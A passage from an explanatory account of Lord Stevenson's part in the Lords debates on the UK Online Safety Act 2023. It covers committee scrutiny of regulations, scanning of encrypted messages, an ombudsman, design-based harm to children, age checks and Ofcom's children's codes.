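Parkinson answered in May that committees could already examine whatever they chose and did not "need a Parkinson rule to do that". He also objected, fairly, that the process was open-ended. Neither Amendment 290 nor Amendment 110 set a deadline for the committee to report, and the six weeks in Amendment 110 began only after it had done so. A slow committee could have delayed child safety measures for months, and peers on all sides were complaining about the wait.

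Stevenson tried again at report stage with Amendment 239, and on 19 July Parkinson gave him an assurance much closer to Grimstone's. The department would tell the relevant committees when it opened a consultation and, where possible, show them draft regulations before formally laying them. The committees could respond as they wished, but ministers would not have to wait for their approval. This assurance amounted to a Parkinson rule, but it does not appear in the Act.

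Two years later Stevenson checked whether his own party was following the rule on showing draft regulations to parliamentary committees. On 15 July 2025 the Lords debated regulations on complaints to Ofcom by campaign groups, which the government had laid on 9 June. Stevenson asked whether the committees had seen the draft first and whether that had been useful, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025). The Labour minister replied that the department had shared it with the relevant committee in each House. She had met both chairs, but she described the rule as "caveated" and did not want a long extra stage to delay important regulations. In the recorded part of her reply, she did not mention any change the committees had brought about.

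Codes of practice show more clearly how late Parliament can become involved. On 30 October 2025 the Lords debated a motion by Clement-Jones regretting that Ofcom's draft children's code for search services had gaps and did not adequately reflect the views of charities and victims' groups. A regret motion cannot stop a code, and the children's code had been in force since July. According to Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Regret* (2025), Clement-Jones said he also regretted having to debate it so long afterwards. Under Amendment 110, a committee would have reported before the code took effect.

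Select committees have also scrutinised the Act without a new rule, as Parkinson said they could. Lewis Silkin's *House of Lords committee seeks views on Online Safety Act* (2026) reported that the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had opened an inquiry that year into how the Act was working, with 14 main questions. The committee called three Ofcom directors to give evidence on 15 September. Such an inquiry can recommend changes to the law or to a code, but the rules it examines are already in place.

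### Approval for scanning private messages

Stevenson thought Ofcom itself might have too much freedom under Clause 110 (unconnected with Amendment 110), which allowed it to order a company to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Critics doubted that a company could scan such messages without weakening the encryption.

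Amendment 202, from Stevenson and Stowell, would have let Ofcom make such an order for an encrypted service only after meeting the relevant requirements of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governs covert surveillance by public bodies. It was a probing amendment, according to UK Parliament's list. It raised an awkward comparison with the police, who need authorisation under surveillance law to watch a suspect, whereas Ofcom could have ordered the scanning of millions of people's messages on its own authority.

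Stevenson also proposed protections for journalists' material and sources. Parkinson replied that the technology would have to be highly accurate at detecting only abuse material, so it was very unlikely to flag a journalist's messages by mistake. The government later added a requirement that Ofcom obtain a report from a skilled person before issuing a notice. The report gives Ofcom expert advice, but Ofcom still makes the decision and does not need the outside approval that Amendment 202 had raised as an idea.

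Nobody has yet tested these safeguards. In its report for 2025 on the power, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026), Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no notices. It could not issue any because the Secretary of State had not yet approved the minimum standards of accuracy.

### The ombudsman

The bill required companies to run complaints procedures, and Ofcom could act against a company whose procedures were poor, but it would not decide individual cases. Someone who asked a platform to remove abuse, or to restore a post it had wrongly deleted, would have no independent body to turn to if the platform refused. The older rules for video-sharing platforms, which the new law was to replace, required an impartial way to settle disputes.

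The Joint Committee had recommended an ombudsman in 2021, and Stevenson took up the idea in Amendment 56. The government objected mainly on practical grounds. It argued that ombudsmen in other industries were expensive, were often underused and dealt mostly with complaints that money could settle. It questioned how one would handle disputes about harmful posts. Ministers also feared that companies would take less care over complaints if they could leave the difficult ones to an ombudsman.

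The Joint Committee's proposal had already addressed part of the objection about cost. Its ombudsman would have taken only cases of significant harm involving higher-risk services, and only after the complainant had tried the other routes. The incentive could also work the other way, because a company that has to pay for each case it loses has good reason to settle early. The government's objection about the subject matter was stronger. An ombudsman for banks can order a refund, but one for social media would often have to decide whether a lawful post broke a company's own rules, possibly after thousands of people had seen it.

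Stevenson mainly emphasized the difficulties facing people who complain. When he returned to the subject in 2025, he explained that each company would have its own procedure but some problems involve several companies at once, and he asked how an ordinary citizen was supposed to cope. For example, a teenager trying to remove an intimate image from four platforms would have to make four complaints under four sets of rules.

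Instead of the ombudsman Lord Stevenson wanted, the government announced on 19 July, after many meetings outside the chamber, that it would take a power to introduce something similar later. Under section 160 of the Act, Ofcom must report on how easily people can report content and make complaints, and on whether companies respond properly and in good time. It must consult representatives of users and children, and advise on whether the Secretary of State should require independent dispute resolution. The Secretary of State then has three months to respond. The government can use section 217 to make companies take part in an independent procedure only after these steps.

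The power is also narrower than Stevenson's proposal because section 217 applies only to Category 1 services. Users of a small but dangerous site would gain nothing from it, and it can have no practical effect until Ofcom has decided which companies are in the category. Ofcom has two years from when section 160 came into force to publish its report. In July 2025 Stevenson told the Lords that he strongly believed in an ombudsman for the whole field and hoped Ofcom would recommend one in the report. Ministers had not imposed the duty by the start of 2026.

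Another route for complaints opened on 1 January 2026. Under the regulations that Stevenson had questioned the previous summer, expert organisations can bring a "super-complaint" to Ofcom about a feature or practice that puts users at significant risk, as Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) explains. Individuals cannot bring a super-complaint, and organisations cannot use one to challenge a decision about a single post. Ofcom normally has 30 days to decide whether the organisation is eligible and a further 90 days to respond. Stevenson welcomed the scheme but, like the Lords committee that had examined the regulations, asked whether Ofcom had the capacity to run it.

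## Harm to children from the design of services

A super-complaint can concern a feature of a service even when nobody has posted anything harmful. Between April and July 2023, peers argued over whether the duties to protect children also covered such features, and the government lost the vote.

Parkinson agreed with Kidron, Stevenson and their allies that a platform's features and design were "often the single biggest factor" in whether a child came to harm. He held that the bill already dealt with them, because Clause 207 defined content as "anything communicated by means of an internet service". On his reading, an algorithm's recommendation and a message from an adult stranger were both content. Kidron, Stevenson and their allies answered that a service can harm a child even if nothing the child sees there is harmful. They feared that a law that tied harm to content would miss those cases.

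### One example under both readings

Suppose a thirteen-year-old watches football clips on an app that starts the next video automatically and sends her an alert whenever she has been away for an hour. The clips are harmless, but the autoplay and alerts keep her awake until two most nights.

On the government's reading, the clips are content, and the company must assess how its features affect the risk to children. But that assessment mainly covered the risk of encountering harmful content, and a football clip is not harmful. Under Clause 209, harm may arise from the way a service disseminates content, so a flood of innocent videos might qualify. Parkinson used that clause to cover algorithms that bombard a user, but in the same speech he refused to extend the strictest duties to "inherently harmless content" that a child encounters repeatedly. The alerts are harder to fit in because the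 company writes them itself, and the bill did not cover a provider's own material, except pornography.

On Kidron's reading, the company would have to assess whether autoplay and constant alerts harm children of that age, and reduce any harm they cause, whatever the videos show.

Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, gave peers a less clear-cut case on 10 July, which Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2023) reproduces. He described a girl called Milly who accepts a search suggestion about weight loss. Infinite scroll brings her one dieting video after another, showing thinner and thinner women. Russell said that none of the videos she has seen by this point meets the definition of primary priority content. She then follows some of the accounts, the platform recommends more extreme ones run by people with eating disorders, and notifications draw her back.

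Parkinson replied that the bill would cover Milly, since the government was amending it to recognise harm that builds up through repetition. He was probably right, because the harm to her still comes from the material, in quantity. The football clips are a better test of whether the two sides really disagreed.

The Joint Committee's report partly supported Parkinson on this point. Clement-Jones read out a passage in which the committee said it thought the risks created by design features were always present but "only materialise when the content concerned is harmful". By July 2023 Clement-Jones, Kidron and Stevenson were asking for more than their own committee had asked for.

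### The four Cs

Kidron had told the House at second reading that the list of harms to children must cover "the four Cs", as Parallel Parliament's *All 23 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023* shows. The four are content (what a child sees), conduct (how people behave towards one another), contact (who can reach the child) and commercial harm. Her example of commercial harm was the recommendation loop that pushes children towards violence and self-hatred because that keeps them watching.

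On 27 April she moved amendments to put this framework into a new schedule and to rewrite the children's risk assessment around it. Stevenson signed three of them (20, 93 and 123). Closing for Labour, he asked Parkinson not to reply that everything was already in the bill, because he wanted one clear statement in one place, even if it repeated other clauses. He recalled shaking at some of the material that Molly Russell had seen, and said he never wanted to tell his grandchildren that the answer lay somewhere in an Act that would take them weeks to understand. He still wanted the bill passed quickly, but warned that he would "not accept a situation where we do not have more" on this subject.

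Parkinson replied much as Stevenson had asked him not to. According to Parallel Parliament, he argued that the bill reflected the principles of all four Cs but did not need to separate them, because under its terms they were all content risks. An adult's unwanted approach to a child, for instance, would be a content harm.

This may have been sound drafting, but it was a strange use of the word "content". An engineer who builds a friend-suggestion tool is unlikely to look for her legal duties under that term. Harding made a similar point in July. She accepted that officials might be right about what the bill covered, but thought such a technical law would leave room for doubt later unless it named these harms.

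### The lists of harmful content and the vote of 10 July

The government met part of the request on 6 July. Amendments 171 and 172 put the categories of harmful content in the bill instead of leaving them to regulations. Primary priority content meant pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The next class, priority content, included bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts.

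Stevenson welcomed the lists and called the parts he disliked "the price we pay" for getting them. He had signed Kidron's Amendment 174, which would have widened the second list, and he wanted that list to include misinformation. Parkinson feared that companies handling posts at great speed would apply vaguer categories too broadly and remove material that children had a right to see. Stevenson's larger complaint was that the House was settling the list of content before it had seen anything equivalent on features. He asked whether ministers could keep the clauses open until it had.

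Peers also discussed "dark patterns" that day, Russell's term for design tricks that keep people on a platform. Clement-Jones thought Russell had found a "thundering great hole in the Bill", because infinite scroll and autoplay caused much of the addiction. Stevenson told Parkinson that the debate had shown beyond doubt that harm could occur separately from content, and that they needed a solution soon.

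Four days later the government offered amendments on cumulative harm, recognising that harm may grow when someone repeatedly encounters the same kind of content, and that a combination of features may raise the risk. Kidron supported the amendments but pointed out that they again treated content as the only source of harm.

Her own Amendment 35 added an item to the children's risk assessment, after the classes of harmful content. Companies would have to assess "features, functionalities or behaviours" that are harmful to children, including those that the design of the service creates. UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2023) lists Stevenson, Harding and the Bishop of Oxford as the amendment's other signatories. Amendments 36 and 37A, which Stevenson also signed, required companies to act on what they found, and Amendment 85 did the same for search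 engines.

Kidron's best example was the friend recommendation. When one thirteen-year-old boy visits the influencer Andrew Tate's pages, a platform steers similar boys there, regardless of what Tate says. One could object that the boys are harmed only because Tate's material is harmful, which makes their case closer to Milly's than to that of the girl with the football clips. In Kidron's other examples, such as the small rewards that make a game compulsive, the harm does not depend on the material.

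She also expected ministers to say that features, unlike pornography, can be good or bad. She answered that a map showing a user's location is useful, while an app showing a child's location to a predator is not, and that livestreaming a school concert differs from livestreaming from a bedroom. Her amendments would make companies ensure that each feature suited the age of the children using it, without banning any.

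Parkinson objected on legal grounds. Under Clause 11(5), he pointed out, the child safety duties already applied to the way a service was "designed, operated and used" as well as to its content, and he feared that companies would exploit any uncertainty created by new wording. He had made a similar objection to Stevenson's purpose clause in April, but had then found a wording he could accept. Kidron asked why the government had defined harm and the safety duties so carefully if the risk assessment was enough.

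Stevenson spoke last before the minister, and began by saying they were "in a bit of a mess—again". He named two problems the bill had not solved. One was amplification, by which a single post can travel round the world and gather anger in the time it takes to read, with no real equivalent offline. The other was commercial pressure. He said the companies were "in it for the money, not the social purpose", and that this pressure produced harms that a definition of content did not capture. He thought the bill probably contained what peers wanted somewhere, but in a form so opaque that it failed to convey what they had said about children like Milly.

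He then asked Parkinson for a guarantee of changes at third reading:

- a stronger Clause 1, with an overarching statement that separated harms arising from content from harms arising from the system
- the wording of Kidron's amendments in the clauses on risk assessment, child safety, search engines and Ofcom's duties
- a better account of harm in Clauses 208 and 209, so that it was not always tied to content

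Stevenson admitted that this was a lot to ask, since the House had already agreed Clause 1 and was about to finish with Clauses 10 and 11, but the government could bring back corrections if it chose. "To vote on this when we are so close seems ridiculous," he said. Labour still had a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party gives its members to attend and vote, and would support Kidron if she pressed her amendment. This was a considerable step for Stevenson, who had offered in February to keep votes to a minimum, and he still hoped that Parkinson would make a vote unnecessary.

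Parkinson offered to keep talking until third reading but did not give the guarantee. He warned that a vote would settle the matter, so the House could not reopen it at third reading. Kidron, who said that ministers had called stand-alone harms a red line, asked for the vote anyway. The Lords passed Amendment 35 by 240 to 168, with three bishops voting for it, according to Church in Parliament (2023). The House then agreed to Amendments 36 and 37A without another division.

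### The Commons' wording and the closing speeches

The defeat did not change the government's view. Parallel Parliament records that later in the report stage the minister let one consequential amendment through but would not do the same for all of Kidron's remaining ones.

At third reading on 6 September, Stevenson thanked Parkinson for his skill in steering the bill. He said Parkinson had turned down Labour's proposals "in the nicest possible way but absolutely firmly". He also credited Parkinson with "managing upwards" in the previous few days and winning concessions for the opposition from his own side.

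On 12 September Scully asked the Commons to reject Kidron's central amendments and offered a compromise on how design affects the risk to children. Wiggin's *UK House of Commons responds to House of Lords amendments* (2023) summarises the compromise. The Lords accepted the result a week later. Under section 11 of the Act, a company assessing the risks to children must consider the different ways children use its service. That now includes features "that affect how much children use the service", such as automatic play.

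This was a real gain for the girl with the football clips. The company has to consider how autoplay prolongs her evening viewing and how that much use affects her risk of harm, and manage the risks it identifies. One can argue that this applies even if every clip is harmless, since the phrase concerns the amount of use. But Parliament had removed the words that settled the question. Unlike Amendment 35, the Act does not list harmful features beside harmful content, so a company's lawyers can still argue that time spent matters only because it exposes a child to more harmful content.

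*Is online safety by design finally within reach*, by Global Action Plan, a campaign group that had backed Kidron, put the aim in more modest terms. The group expected companies to stop promoting harmful posts for profit, not to remove billions of them. The agreed text goes a good way towards that, but it is less certain to help when the content is harmless and the harm comes from habitual use.

Stevenson did not reopen the argument on 19 September, saying there was very little left to say. He said the internet would now be much safer for children, though this was probably only the first of several bills. He found it odd that a Parliament with such archaic rules had managed to regulate a technology that most of its members struggled to understand. He also defended his February offer to cooperate, which had raised worries about stifling scrutiny. He thought cooperation had encouraged scrutiny,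 because people had listened to one another and changed their positions during the debates. Parkinson admitted that he had doubted it would work and credited Stevenson for the tone he had set.

### Age checks, advertising and bereaved parents

Kidron's amendments concerned what happens to children once they are on a service. By July the government had also shifted considerably on age checks, which control whether children can reach some material at all. Its Amendment 38, which Kidron signed, required social networks and similar services to use "highly effective" age verification or estimation to keep children from primary priority content. Services that banned the material for everyone were exempt, and Parkinson expected them to rely on moderation and users' reports.

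The word "proportionate" remained, which allowed a provider's size and capacity to be taken into account. Parkinson had defended this in May, arguing that the law would apply to voluntary groups as well as to some of the largest companies in the world. The Conservative Lord Bethell proposed Amendment 39, under which providers could not use their size as an excuse in relation to pornography. The Labour peer Baroness Ritchie, who signed the amendment, said that being smaller than a supermarket does not entitle a corner shop to sell alcohol to a child.

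Stevenson did not sign the amendment but made the same argument from the front bench. He supported proportionality as a general rule, but said it would be "a complete travesty" if a small company could avoid what should be an absolute bar by claiming it could not afford to comply. The Act still lists size and capacity among the factors that determine what is proportionate under the child safety duties, but its age-check requirement has no exception for small providers. Since July 2025 Ofcom has expected highly effective age checks from every service that allows pornography, whatever its size.

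Lord Allan said that adults, who made up more than 85% of users, would have to go through the same age checks. He hoped they could prove their age once to a trusted company and then show other sites a certificate containing no personal data. Stevenson shared the concern about privacy and signed Kidron's Amendments 125 and 217, which would have added privacy principles to the rules on age checks. Parkinson refused them, saying that the bill already protected privacy and that the new wording implied people's data could never be used for more than one purpose.

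Stevenson's Amendment 27 would have required companies to prevent children from encountering targeted paid-for advertising. Parkinson answered on 2 May that the bill concerned material from users, including paid posts by influencers, and that the government was looking at online advertising in a separate programme. Stevenson accepted that but said peers had been waiting some time for the programme's report, which was rumoured to be ready. Parkinson could not give him a date. The government published its response that July, concentrating on illegal advertisements and on advertisements to children for products they may not legally buy. It did not propose the general protection that Stevenson wanted. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, prohibits online platforms from showing children advertisements based on profiling.

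Kidron led the campaign to give coroners and bereaved parents access to a dead child's data, and Stevenson supported her. At second reading he had paid tribute to Molly Russell's father, Ian, for his willingness to share his family's story. Molly died in 2017, and the inquest did not conclude until 2022, after a long struggle to obtain her data. The government itself introduced the changes. Ofcom can now demand information from companies on behalf of a coroner investigating a child's death, and categorised services must explain how they handle parents' requests. The Act did not give parents a direct right to the data, and at first it did not stop companies from deleting data before a coroner asked for it. Parliament addressed that gap in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

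### What Ofcom's children's codes ask of companies

Ofcom published its codes for protecting children in April 2025, and they took effect that July. The codes describe recommender systems as one of the main ways children encounter harmful material. Where the risk is medium or high, a provider should keep likely primary priority content out of children's feeds and give less prominence to other harmful content, such as violent videos. Large services with higher risks should also let children indicate what they do not want to see. Other measures deal with contact and conduct, such as letting children decline group chat invitations and block other users.

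Milly could benefit a good deal from these measures if the platform's software correctly classifies the videos, but the girl with the football clips gets almost nothing from them. Ofcom's assessment of risks to children discusses features that increase the time they spend online, but Ofcom does not tell companies in its 2025 codes to switch off autoplay, end infinite scroll or stop sending alerts at night. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed further measures, including limits on how viewers can interact with children's livestreams. These limits would restrict a feature directly, though mainly to protect children from other people.

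Kidron has criticised Ofcom for falling short of the safety by design that Parliament intended. Ian Russell said he was dismayed by the codes' lack of ambition. The Online Safety Act Network, a group that follows how the law is working, has pointed out that a platform can identify autoplay as a danger in its own assessment and still do nothing about it if the code contains no measure on the subject, because following the code counts as compliance. Ofcom responds that it needs evidence before it recommends a measure to thousands of companies, and that it will add to the codes over time. This is a reasonable way to write rules, but it gives companies, which hold most of the evidence about their own features, little reason to hurry.

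In January 2026 the government announced a consultation on children's use of social media, covering a possible ban for under-16s and restrictions on features such as streaks and infinite scrolling. The restrictions on features would apply regardless of the content children were viewing.
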